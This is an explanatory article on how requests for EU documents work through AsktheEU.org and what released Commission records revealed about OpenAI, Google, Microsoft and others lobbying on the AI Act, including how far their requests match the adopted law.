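# AsktheEU.org and the European Commission's documents on AI Act lobbying

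## What is AsktheEU.org, and how does a request for a Commission document work?

AsktheEU.org is a public website where people can request documents from European Union bodies. Access Info Europe, a Madrid non-profit that campaigns for the right to information, runs the site. A user picks an EU body and writes a request. The site e-mails the request to that body and publishes it, along with the correspondence that follows and any files the body releases. From 2023 on, campaign researchers and journalists used the site to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for records of its meetings with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

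AsktheEU.org opened on 28 September 2011, International Right to Know Day. It runs on Alaveteli, software built by the British organisation mySociety that also powers the UK request site WhatDoTheyKnow.com. According to Access Info Europe's *New one-stop portal makes requests for EU documents easy* (2011), EU bodies were receiving only around 12,000 requests a year from a region of 500 million people. Helen Darbishire, Access Info Europe's director, complained that only "a small clique of lobbyists, academics and NGOs" could master the existing system. The site publishes requests and replies immediately, which was meant to save people from asking for the same file twice. The dated record also lets anyone see how long a body took to answer and what grounds it gave for any refusal.

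Users made 214 requests in the first year. Access Info Europe counted 37% of them as fully successful and 28% as partly successful. EU bodies refused 13 requests (6%) and replied to another 40 (19%) that they did not hold the information. The remaining tenth or so were presumably still waiting for an answer. The 400th request came in early 2013. The Access Info Europe home page for the site shows no running total today, but a request for the Commission president's text messages, which led to an Ombudsman case in 2021, has the number 9413 in its web address. If the numbers run in sequence, users had made more than nine thousand requests by then.

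### From request to reply

*Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (European Parliament and Council, 2001), the EU's access-to-documents law, gives the right to request documents to every EU citizen and to any person or organisation resident or registered in an EU country. Requesters do not have to say why they want a document. The European Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about EU bodies, ruled on this after the Commission refused to handle requests from an investigative journalist who worked through AsktheEU.org. It held that a requester's intentions are irrelevant under the regulation and that the refusal was maladministration.

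The European Commission sets out how it handles requests in an annex to its rules of procedure, Decision (EU) 2024/3080 of 4 December 2024. Older internal rules governed the AI Act requests of 2023 and most of 2024, but the regulation sets the deadlines, which have not changed.

The first request is called the initial application. The deadline runs from the day the Commission registers it, which may be later than the day the user sends it. If the wording is too vague for officials to identify the documents, they ask for clarification, and the deadline runs only from the answer. Under the 2024 rules, the request lapses if the requester does not reply within seven working days. Registration also sets a cut-off date for the documents covered, so the request does not cover a meeting note that an official writes the following week.

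The responsible department then has 15 working days to release the documents in full or in part, or refuse. For the AI Act, that department is usually DG CONNECT, which handles digital policy and drafted the law. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2000)30* reproduces Article 7 of the regulation, which allows one extension of 15 working days "in exceptional cases", such as a request for a very large number of documents. The department must notify the requester in advance and give detailed reasons.

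Large requests often lead to negotiation. Officials may informally ask the requester to accept fewer documents or a narrower subject, which the rules call a "fair solution". The European Commission doesn't allow its departments to extend the deadline or send documents in batches as part of this negotiation, even if the requester would like that. If the two sides can't agree, the department may reduce the request, but it must first examine the alternatives and explain why they would be unreasonable. Someone researching lobbying who requests "all contacts with Google since 2021" is therefore likely to face pressure to narrow the request. A request for the notes of one meeting is harder to narrow, but the requester must already know that the meeting took place.

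If a company wrote the document, the Commission normally consults the company before release and gives it at least five working days to respond. The company cannot veto the release. If the Commission decides to release the document over the company's explicit objection, it must wait another ten working days, during which the company can ask the EU's General Court to stop the release.

A requester who gets a refusal or a redacted document (one with parts blacked out) has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, the internal appeal. A requester who hears nothing before the deadline can also appeal. The appeal goes to the Commission's Secretariat-General rather than the department that refused, and the Secretary-General decides with the agreement of the Legal Service. The Commission again has 15 working days to reply, extendable once. Over both stages, it has at most 60 working days,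 about twelve weeks. On average it takes much longer, according to the legal commentary *Inconsistent and Imprecise Explanations*.

Appealing often gets a requester more access. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), first replies gave full access to 28.5% of the documents, partial access to 48.7% and none to 22.8%. On appeal, the Secretariat-General upheld the first reply for 34.3% of the documents it reviewed and gave wider access to the rest. Between 2021 and 2025, initial applications fell from 8,420 to 6,434, while appeals, formally called confirmatory applications, nearly doubled from 355 to 697.

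After a second refusal, the requester can sue in the General Court or complain to the Ombudsman. The court can annul the refusal, and the Commission must then decide again. The Ombudsman can only recommend that the Commission release the document.

### Grounds for withholding

The Commission may withhold all or part of a document only under an exception in Article 4 of the regulation. Five of these exceptions matter most for lobbying records. The percentages are the Commission's own figures for 2025. They show each exception's share of all exceptions that Commission departments applied in first replies to requests on any subject.

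| Exception | What it can cover in a lobbying record | Can a public interest in disclosure outweigh it? | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, Article 4(1)(b) | Names and contact details of officials and company staff | No | 54.6% |
| International relations, Article 4(1)(a) | Remarks about talks with the United States or other governments | No | 5.6% |
| Commercial interests, Article 4(2) | Product plans, business strategy | Yes | 13.9% |
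| Court proceedings and legal advice, Article 4(2) | Opinions of the Commission's Legal Service | Yes | 2.4% |
| Decision-making, Article 4(3) | Internal views on a position the Commission has or had yet to settle | Yes | 6.6% |

In *Making the Right to EU Documents a Reality*, a set of recommendations for Access Info Europe, Rachel Hanna draws on court rulings to argue that an institution citing an exception must show how disclosure would specifically and actually harm the protected interest. It should then black out only the passages that would cause the harm. The bar is higher for the decision-making exception, because the regulation allows refusal only if disclosure would "seriously undermine" the process.

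Privacy works differently from the rest. There is no general public-interest override, but a requester can still obtain a name by showing, under the EU's data protection rules, that they need it for a specific purpose in the public interest. The European Commission normally discloses some names without this justification, including those of commissioners, members of their cabinets (their personal offices of political advisers), staff at director level or above, and chief executives and equivalent representatives of companies. A released note would therefore probably name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not the public affairs manager who arranged his visit.

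### What a request can reach

The regulation defines a document broadly, as any content, in any medium, about the policies, activities and decisions within an institution's responsibility. For a lobbying meeting, that can include the company's e-mail asking for the meeting, the briefing that staff prepare for the commissioner or official attending, and any minutes or back-to-office report (BTO), a short note that officials write after a meeting. Companies also send position papers, sometimes with the amendments they want.

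These records are different kinds of evidence. A position paper gives a company's demands in its own words. A BTO gives an official's account of them, which is usually compressed and is often the only record of what anyone said. A briefing is weaker evidence about the conversation because staff write it beforehand. It shows what the Commission planned to say, but the actual discussion may have been different.

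The European Commission refuses requests that would require it to create a new document, so a requester can't make it reconstruct a phone call that nobody wrote down. It is also hard to prove that a missing document exists. According to Delano's *Court rules in favour of NY Times in Pfizergate case*, the General Court said in May 2025 that when an institution declares that a document does not exist, the court presumes this is true unless the applicant produces "relevant and consistent evidence" against it. The *New York Times* did so in its case over text messages between Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, and the head of Pfizer, but few requesters will have that kind of evidence about a conversation at a conference.

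A lot of material that falls between formal notes and unrecorded chats exists only for a while. The Commission automatically deletes e-mails after six months unless someone registers them in its records system, and its 2024 rules exempt successive drafts and informal exchanges between staff from registration. The European Ombudsman found maladministration when the Commission treated unregistered drafts of another law as documents it did not hold. The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* reports that Teresa Anjinho, the current Ombudsman, called in October 2026 for an overhaul of the 2001 law to reflect how institutions make decisions in a digital age.

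### The dispute over postal addresses

No deadline runs until the Commission registers a request, so its conditions for registration matter. In early May 2014 it began telling AsktheEU.org users that it might not register their requests without a postal address. Access Info Europe (2014) objected that the regulation contains no such requirement. The site also published all correspondence in real time, so it could not pass on a home address without making it public. The Commission answered that it needed to guarantee delivery of decisions that people might appeal. It also said that it wanted to reserve scarce resources for "honest and serious" applicants, and argued that anyone with an e-mail account can invent an identity.

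Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, took up the question in case 682/2014/JF, after the Commission refused to register a request from an intern at Access Info Europe. She proposed a settlement in September 2015 and, when the Commission kept its policy, issued a formal recommendation on 16 December 2016. She agreed that requesters must give their real names, but not that everyone had to give a postal address. Registered post proves that a decision arrived, but she reasoned that an electronic acknowledgement can too, and the EU's own recruitment office already notified job candidates through an online mailbox. The Commission could guard against false identities by checking the applicants it had reason to doubt. The Commission objected that collecting acknowledgements by e-mail was impractical with more than 300 confirmatory applications a year, but O'Reilly was not convinced that registered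 letters were any less work. She called the blanket requirement maladministration and asked the Commission to drop it wherever the applicant supplied a suitable alternative, such as an e-mail address.

Eight years later the Commission wrote the requirement into its rules. Article 9(3) of the annex to Decision (EU) 2024/3080 obliges applicants to state their country of residence and postal address, and the Commission does not process requests without an address. The European Commission's *Privacy statement* on access to documents also makes the "EU country of nationality" compulsory. This seems hard to reconcile with the regulation, which also covers residents who are not EU citizens.

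The Commission now also argues that it must check whether the applicant is a citizen or resident and so has the right of access. This is a better argument than the one about registered letters, though an address proves little about citizenship. The check also does little to control who reads the document, because under the same 2024 rules anything the Commission releases to one applicant becomes available to the public, in Europe or outside it.

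The number of requests that fail for lack of an address is unknown. The European Commission closed 1,937 initial applications in 2025 without a decision under the regulation, up from 1,321 in 2024. These include requests that missed a procedural requirement, stayed too vague, or belonged under other laws, and the report gives no breakdown.

Two lawsuits challenge the 2024 rules on other grounds. Access Info Europe brought the first in March 2025 with Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, and Päivi Leino-Sandberg; Agence Europe gives its number as T-146/25. Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025) lists the applicants' objections, which include a narrower definition of "document", new exceptions to registration and the deletion of text messages, but not the address rule. ClientEarth, an environmental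 law organisation, filed the second suit on 22 September 2025 (ClientEarth, 2025). The rules were still in force on 28 October 2026, when media outlets and press freedom groups wrote to von der Leyen asking her to revoke them. Their letter appears in PEN International's *European Union* (2026).

### The AI Act and the three release channels

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues and reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted the law in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI. Uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, are allowed but must meet its strictest requirements. General-purpose AI,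 such as the models behind ChatGPT, can be used for many tasks. In the 2023 debates, people often called these models "foundation models".

Commission records of lobbying on the AI Act have reached the public in three ways. One is a request on AsktheEU.org, where anyone can read the whole exchange, including refusals. Another is a request to the Commission by other means, such as e-mail or the Commission's own portal. In that case, the public may see only the document that the requester or the Commission later publishes, and has to rely on them for an account of how it was released. The third is a request to a national government, under that country's own law, for papers it holds. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* explains that a government that receives a request for an EU institution's document must in principle consult that institution first, or may instead pass the request on to it.

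## What did the documents show about OpenAI?

In June 2022 OpenAI told European Commission officials that it was worried about the AI Act treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. Three months later it sent officials a seven-page paper with proposed new wording for parts of the Act. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 matches only some of those requests. The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the changes that match its requests.

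Billy Perrigo (2023) broke the story in TIME on 20 June 2023 with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. He quoted Commission records of two meetings, and TIME published OpenAI's paper in full. TIME obtained its documents from the Commission through freedom of information requests, but the article does not mention AsktheEU.org. People did request OpenAI records through the site that spring and summer, but the main release came months after the article, so it cannot have been TIME's source.

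### Meetings with the Commission

On 4 May 2023, in a request titled *Exchanges with OpenAI*, the researcher Margarida da Silva asked DG CONNECT for all reports of its meetings with OpenAI and all correspondence with the company. The Commission registered the request as case 2023/2602 and released files only after she appealed. She received four back-to-office reports, another meeting file, a meeting request and two files of feedback to public consultations on AI, along with a reply letter and a list of documents.

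Two other users asked about meetings with the office of Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital and competition policy. The journalist Maximilian Henning (2023), in *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, received minutes, a steering brief and correspondence about OpenAI's request for the meeting. Bram Vranken (2023), in *Meetings on the AI Act*, requested records of a meeting with OpenAI on 31 March 2023 on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Commission sent him the files on the May meeting instead. When he pointed out that the March records were missing, it released the minutes of that meeting too.

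| Meeting | OpenAI met | Files released on AsktheEU.org | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2022 | DG CONNECT | Back-to-office report | 2023/2602 |
| 16 June 2022 | DG CONNECT | Back-to-office report | 2023/2602 |
| 31 March 2023 | Roberto Viola, head of DG CONNECT | Back-to-office report, meeting request | 2023/2602 |
| 31 March 2023 | Vestager's cabinet | Minutes, meeting request | 2023/3903 |
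| 31 May 2023 | Vestager or her cabinet | Minutes, steering brief, correspondence | 2023/3299 and 2023/3903 |
| San Francisco, no date in the file name | DG CONNECT | Back-to-office report | 2023/2602 |
| 21 March 2024 | Olivier Guersent, head of DG Competition | Two e-mail files | 2025/0960 |

The file names are evidence that these contacts took place, but not of what anyone said. One file name in the DG CONNECT release includes the date 13.04.24, almost a year after da Silva's request. The date may be a mistake for 13 April 2022. Another file is feedback on an "AI white paper", which refers to a Commission consultation, not the paper OpenAI wrote in 2022. No file name in the release clearly matches OpenAI's paper, although da Silva had asked for all correspondence.

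Da Silva (2023) sent a second request titled *Exchanges with OpenAI* to the Commission's justice department, which released one document, a briefing file for the cabinet of Commissioner Didier Reynders. The file's name included "Bilderberg Visit Washington".

The 2024 meeting took place eight days after Parliament approved the final Act. In *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*, Da Silva (2025) asked DG Competition for the minutes and all correspondence. She received a reply letter and two redacted e-mail files about a meeting request from OpenAI's general counsel, but no file labelled as minutes. Nothing in the file names connects the meeting with the AI Act.

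Perrigo's excerpts describe parts of two earlier meetings. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels, presumably at the meeting of 16 June. According to the Commission's record, they wanted officials to clarify the Act's risk framework and tell them how OpenAI could help. They were concerned that the Act would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk and that more systems would fall into that category by default.

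An anonymous Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away from the June meeting thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", like other big technology companies. But the source said OpenAI's employees never explicitly asked for lighter rules and did not describe the rules they would prefer. On this evidence, OpenAI did not make its demands until September.

The other record is of a meeting on 31 March 2023, where OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. An employee told officials that "learning by operating" was very important, by which OpenAI meant releasing models and adjusting them as the public used them. OpenAI also said it could adjust a model's instructions to make the model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had got around such refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety filters. The passages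 he quoted contain no request to change the Act. The Commission holds two records of meetings with OpenAI on that date, and he did not specify which one he had.

Sam Altman was blunter in public, telling Reuters in May 2023 that the current draft of the Act "would be overregulating" but that he had heard "it's going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). TIME contrasted OpenAI's public calls for regulation with its lobbying behind the scenes. This contrast fits 2022 better than the weeks before its article, when Altman was openly criticising the Act.

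### The white paper of September 2022

OpenAI sent its paper to officials at the Commission and the Council while the Council and Parliament were amending the Commission's proposal. One copy has a Commission registration stamp dated 11 May 2023, eight months after OpenAI sent it. In the paper, OpenAI praised the EU for attempting a comprehensive law and commented on four parts of the drafts.

OpenAI objected to a rule on general-purpose AI in a Council draft of June 2022. The draft exempted providers from the high-risk rules if their instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that this discouraged companies from studying misuse, because those that did would find such reasons. It proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took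 reasonable steps against it.

This is a sensible objection to the Council's wording, but OpenAI's replacement did not require anyone outside the company to check the assessments. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI was in effect saying "trust us to self-regulate". He noted that the company boasted about its safety measures but resisted letting lawmakers make them a legal minimum.

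OpenAI also objected to an amendment in a Parliament committee report of April 2022. The amendment would have made AI systems high-risk if they generated text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". It also covered some realistic audio and video of existing people. OpenAI argued that this could make GPT-3, its language model, and DALL·E, its image generator, "inherently high-risk" because they were theoretically capable of producing such content. It wanted lawmakers to drop the amendment and rely on Article 52 of the draft, which required companies to disclose that content was artificial. OpenAI suggested that the article could require measures such as watermarking, or the ability to confirm whether content came from a provider's system.

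The draft required a new conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". OpenAI said in the paper that this could delay safety improvements, such as responses to new kinds of hate speech. It asked for an exemption for safety changes that the provider did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If such harm occurred or became likely, the provider would have to undo the change and get a new assessment before reintroducing it.

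Finally, OpenAI wanted narrower entries for education and employment on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It accepted that AI should count as high-risk if it makes employment decisions or is a primary input to them. But one of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, which the draft might have covered under "advertising vacancies", and helping an examiner write test questions might have counted as "assessing students". OpenAI proposed rewriting the entries to focus on uses with a "material impact" on someone's job or educational opportunities. It also welcomed a proposal by the Czech presidency of the Council to let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list.

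### Did OpenAI get what it asked for?

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, told Perrigo. The article quotes her just after reporting that Parliament had left out the amendment on content that could pass as human-made, and she was right about that amendment. Perrigo also reported that lawmakers had made several of OpenAI's proposed changes in the "final text" of the law, but the text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 was only its position for the trilogues, as European Sources Online's timeline confirms.

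The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives a more mixed result:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted | Did OpenAI get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose AI from the high-risk rules if the provider excludes risky uses and works against misuse | General-purpose AI is not high-risk by default, but providers of the models have separate duties | Partly |
| Drop the amendment on content that could pass as human-made or authentic | The high-risk list has no such entry; Article 50 sets transparency duties | Yes |
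| Exempt safety updates from new conformity assessments | No general exemption for safety updates | No |
| Narrow the education and employment entries | The entries remain broad, but Article 6(3) exempts some supporting uses | Partly |
| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | Article 7(3) gives it this power | Yes |

OpenAI avoided the classification it feared for general-purpose AI, but the AI Act still regulates it. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI supported making foundation models a separate category, so the company may have been content with the structure, though it did not ask for these duties in its 2022 paper.

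Article 50 replaced the draft Article 52 that OpenAI wanted to rely on. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. This is close to the watermarking that OpenAI had suggested as one option among others.

Article 6(3) is harder to score. It exempts a system on the high-risk list if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

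- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Recital 53, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, says that a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance of a decision.

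OpenAI's examples seem to fit. A tool that polishes a recruiter's draft job description improves finished human work, and a tool that suggests exam questions arguably does preparatory work. The employment entry also changed, from "advertising vacancies" to placing targeted job advertisements. But lawmakers did not adopt OpenAI's wording, which would have limited the main employment entry to systems "intended to make decisions" about a person's suitability. They also expanded the education entry to cover AI that monitors students for cheating during tests.

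It is still unclear how much the exemption will matter in practice. The European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

### Did OpenAI's requests cause the changes?

A match between OpenAI's paper and the law does not show that lawmakers adopted the idea because of OpenAI. The clearest example is the power to remove uses from the high-risk list, which appears in both. The Czech presidency proposed it in July 2022, and OpenAI endorsed it in the paper it sent two months later.

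The exemption in Article 6(3) is more suggestive of OpenAI's influence. Leufer told Perrigo that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The timing fits, and in both the paper and the Act the test is whether an effect is "material". But "material" is an ordinary word in legal drafting, and several institutions worked on the exemption. The Council's position of December 2022 exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Parliament then let companies notify authorities that their systems posed no significant harm, and the Commission proposed a filter with three conditions during the trilogues. Other companies also pressed for a narrower high-risk category, including Google and Microsoft, which had far larger lobbying operations than OpenAI.

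The amendment on human-like text is the best match, but the sequence of events doesn't fit well with the claim that the paper led Parliament to drop it. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while the amendment was Parliament's. Six months later, in March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators were still proposing to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex texts without human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that conservative members such as Axel Voss opposed this because it would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". Parliament dropped the idea over the following months. OpenAI may have helped persuade members, but some of them had their own reasons to object.

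OpenAI told TIME that it had commented on the draft "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." It did not name them in the statement TIME printed. If officials did ask, that would explain why OpenAI wrote the paper and make it look less like an unsolicited campaign. What OpenAI asked for would still be just as self-interested, and officials may well pay more attention to comments they have requested.

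The missing evidence is probably in Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory counted seven meetings between OpenAI and members of Parliament in 2023, four of them in March, when the proposal on text generators was under discussion. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told the group that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT's capabilities to her, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". Access requests do not cover individual members' records of such meetings, so the public knows little about the other conversations except that they happened.

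## What did the documents show about Google, Microsoft and other companies?

Google and Microsoft wanted the AI Act to regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying general-purpose models largely alone. Most duties would then fall on companies that build or use products based on a model, instead of on the model's maker. They got only part of what they wanted, because the adopted Act puts duties on model makers, including the training-data disclosure that Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed.

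Most of the evidence comes from two reports by Corporate Europe Observatory. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Camille Schyns, 2023) covers the lobbying up to February 2023. *Byte by byte* followed in November, during the trilogues.

### Where the documents came from

| Document | Date | Recipient or meeting partner | Release channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's e-mails asking for a meeting | 26 April 2021 | Commission | Request to the Commission |
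| Minutes of a meeting with Microsoft | 9 July 2021 | Roberto Viola, DG CONNECT | Request to the Commission |
| Google's paper on general-purpose AI | 11 July 2022 | Commission | Request to the Commission |
| Minutes of a meeting with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | No date given | Ursula von der Leyen | Request to the Commission |
| Minutes of a meeting with Microsoft | March 2023 | Commission | Request to the Commission, probably on AsktheEU.org |
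| Minutes of a meeting with Spotify | 24 May 2023 | Vestager's cabinet | AsktheEU.org |
| Minutes of a meeting with Snap | 25 May 2023 | Vestager's cabinet | AsktheEU.org |
| Uber's objection to the employment category | No date given | Commission | Not stated |
| Google's trilogue papers | September and October 2023 | National governments | Request to the Swedish government |
| Microsoft's trilogue papers, one dated 13 October | Autumn 2023 | National governments | Request to the Swedish government |
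| Meta's 134-page table of amendments | 2023 | National governments | Request to the Swedish government |

Schyns attributes her Commission records to freedom of information requests without naming AsktheEU.org. The link to the site is stronger for 2023. The site's page for the group's campaigner, Bram Vranken, lists a request about a Microsoft meeting on 2 March 2023, and the Commission answered the request that May. The Commission released the Spotify and Snap minutes to Vranken together with some of the OpenAI records. Snap's objection may come from a later meeting, though, because the Commission also released a briefing and a follow-up letter from Snap's 26 June meeting with the cabinet in response to *Vestager cabinet meetings on AI Act* (Vranken, 2023).

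Diplomats who negotiate in the Council do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and requests to the Commission could not show how companies lobbied them. Companies sent these diplomats position papers during the trilogues, and Sweden released its copies. Corporate Europe Observatory published the papers in full, so readers can check its quotations against the originals.

The reports overstate what some of the Commission records show. Five days after the Commission proposed the Act, Microsoft asked for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front" and Europe's position between the United States and China. The July 2021 minutes mention a discussion of the draft's "possible impact on start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Schyns presents this as Microsoft's argument that the Act would hurt small firms, but it is unclear from the sentence she quotes who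 raised the subject. Pichai told von der Leyen that transatlantic cooperation on responsible AI mattered even more since Russia's aggression against Ukraine, but the quoted passage contains no request to change the Act.

Smaller companies had narrower objections. Uber found it "problematic" that the Act would classify all AI used in employment as high-risk without assessing each case. Uber assigns work to drivers through software, so the category could cover its core business. Snap objected to the high-risk label for biometric categorisation, which sorts people by physical features. Spotify raised concerns about "the high-risk categories", but Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't report which ones.

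The trilogue papers are much more specific. Meta copied the format of the negotiators' working document, which set out the three institutions' positions side by side. It put "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the negotiators' compromise, with reasons for rewording dozens of articles.

In a paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked lawmakers to focus "only on the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. It may well have, but the wording alone is weak evidence of that, because Google had already asked in early September for rules limited to "the most capable foundation models" in high-risk uses.

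### Regulate the use, not the model

The main argument in the Google and Microsoft papers has four steps:

1. The Act sorts AI by the harm a use could cause. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a spam filter is not.
2. A general-purpose model can do both jobs and many others, most of them harmless, so it has no single level of risk. Google wrote in July 2022 that such systems "are not themselves high-risk".
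3. The high-risk duties assume a known purpose. A company can't check whether its data suit a task, or plan how people will supervise the system, before it knows what the task is. Google said these duties "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice".
4. The company that adapts a model for hiring knows the purpose, so it should carry the duties.

The companies' private position in the released records matched their public one. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, made the same case publicly in April 2022 at a Politico event that Google sponsored. Microsoft made it that autumn in an open letter to the Czech presidency of the Council. In the minutes from March 2023, Microsoft asked for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

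Google and Microsoft's position was also close to the Commission's original view. According to minutes of Council meetings that Schyns obtained through Sweden's representation to the EU, the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". In 2022 France, which then held the Council presidency, proposed separate requirements for general-purpose AI. Google complained to the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of these systems.

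Critics answered that the company at the end of the chain often can't do what the Act would require of it. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has not seen the training data and cannot retrain the model to remove a bias. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign a letter against rules for general-purpose AI. The letter came from BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft founded. The alliance advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for small firms.

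Allied for Startups, a lobby group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed anyway. It told Schyns that it forms its positions with its start-up members and that "many European startups are in the scope, too". That is a fair point about start-ups that make their own models, but it doesn't apply to those that only build on someone else's.

Other critics focused on the Council draft's exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* objected that developers could escape responsibility with a "boilerplate legal disclaimer". AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, criticised a later presidency proposal that paired such terms of use with "reasonable efforts" to detect abuse. It expected this to become a "paper tiger" once many companies used the models.

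Each side is right about different duties. Only the firm selling the recruitment tool knows who will use its scores and how, and only the model's maker knows what went into the training. The adopted Act divides the duties roughly this way. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the law, gives the example of the German software company SAP. If SAP builds a recruitment system on another company's model, it must meet the high-risk requirements, and the model's maker must give SAP technical information and help it comply.

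### Meeting counts and interviews

Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Industry and trade associations accounted for 84 of them, civil society for 12, and academics or research institutes for one. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets. These numbers come from public registers of officials' meetings, not from released files. They leave out contacts below senior level, such as those of the DG CONNECT units that worked on the Act. Vranken requested records of those units' contacts separately.

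The group also counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament had registered in 2023 by 12 October. About two-thirds were with industry. These figures are less reliable because only the members leading work on a law had to report their meetings, and some did so only after Schyns contacted them for the earlier report. Members' assistants did not have to report theirs, although one assistant told her that assistants and advisers do the drafting.

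The counts are good evidence of unequal access. They can't show what anyone said in a meeting or whether it changed an official's mind.

Several of the most striking claims in the two reports rest on interviews. Schyns spoke to about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and several told her that lobbyists for large technology companies worked full-time on general-purpose AI. Toffaletti's account of the BSA letter also comes from an interview. For the November report, a Green member of Parliament described Microsoft staff pushing for voluntary commitments, and an unnamed source in the trilogues said Germany increasingly supported France. Another anonymous source, who helped write technical standards for AI, said companies "pay to buy the votes" by placing consultants in the working groups. The released papers neither confirm nor refute these claims, but they do support the quotations about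 what companies asked for.

### How much did the companies get?

| Request | Company | The Act as adopted | Did the company get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specific section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft, 2022 | Articles 51 to 55 regulate the models | No |
| Rules only for the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Basic duties for general-purpose models, more for those with systemic risk | Partly |
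| No special tier for advanced models | Google, October 2023 | Article 51 creates one | No |
| Delete copyright disclosure | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Article 53 requires a public summary of training content | No |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Article 55 requires testing, but not by outsiders | Yes |
| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Article 50 also covers chatbots and generated text | No |
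| Replace "environmental impact" with "energy efficiency" | Microsoft | Makers must document energy consumption | Largely |

The companies lost most clearly on copyright. Microsoft called disclosure "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta argued that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Parliament's draft, which the German industry association Bitkom (2023) quotes, required a public summary of "training data protected under copyright law". Article 53 of the final Act is broader and covers all content used for training.

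The argument then moved to how detailed a summary needs to be. In a statement on the Act's adoption, published by the Council of the EU, France asked for a template that would balance copyright holders' rights against business confidentiality.

Articles 51 and 52 set out how a model is classified as having systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models have extra duties under Article 55, including protecting them against cyberattacks. Google had asked negotiators to reject a separate tier of this kind, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing the car.

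These provisions count against Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the lobbying succeeded. In February 2023 Schyns wrote that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect", because the Council had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. She thought the trilogues were highly unlikely to produce strict obligations. In November the group concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing much-needed requirements for foundation models. Both reports came out before the December agreement, so they were based on drafts of the Act.

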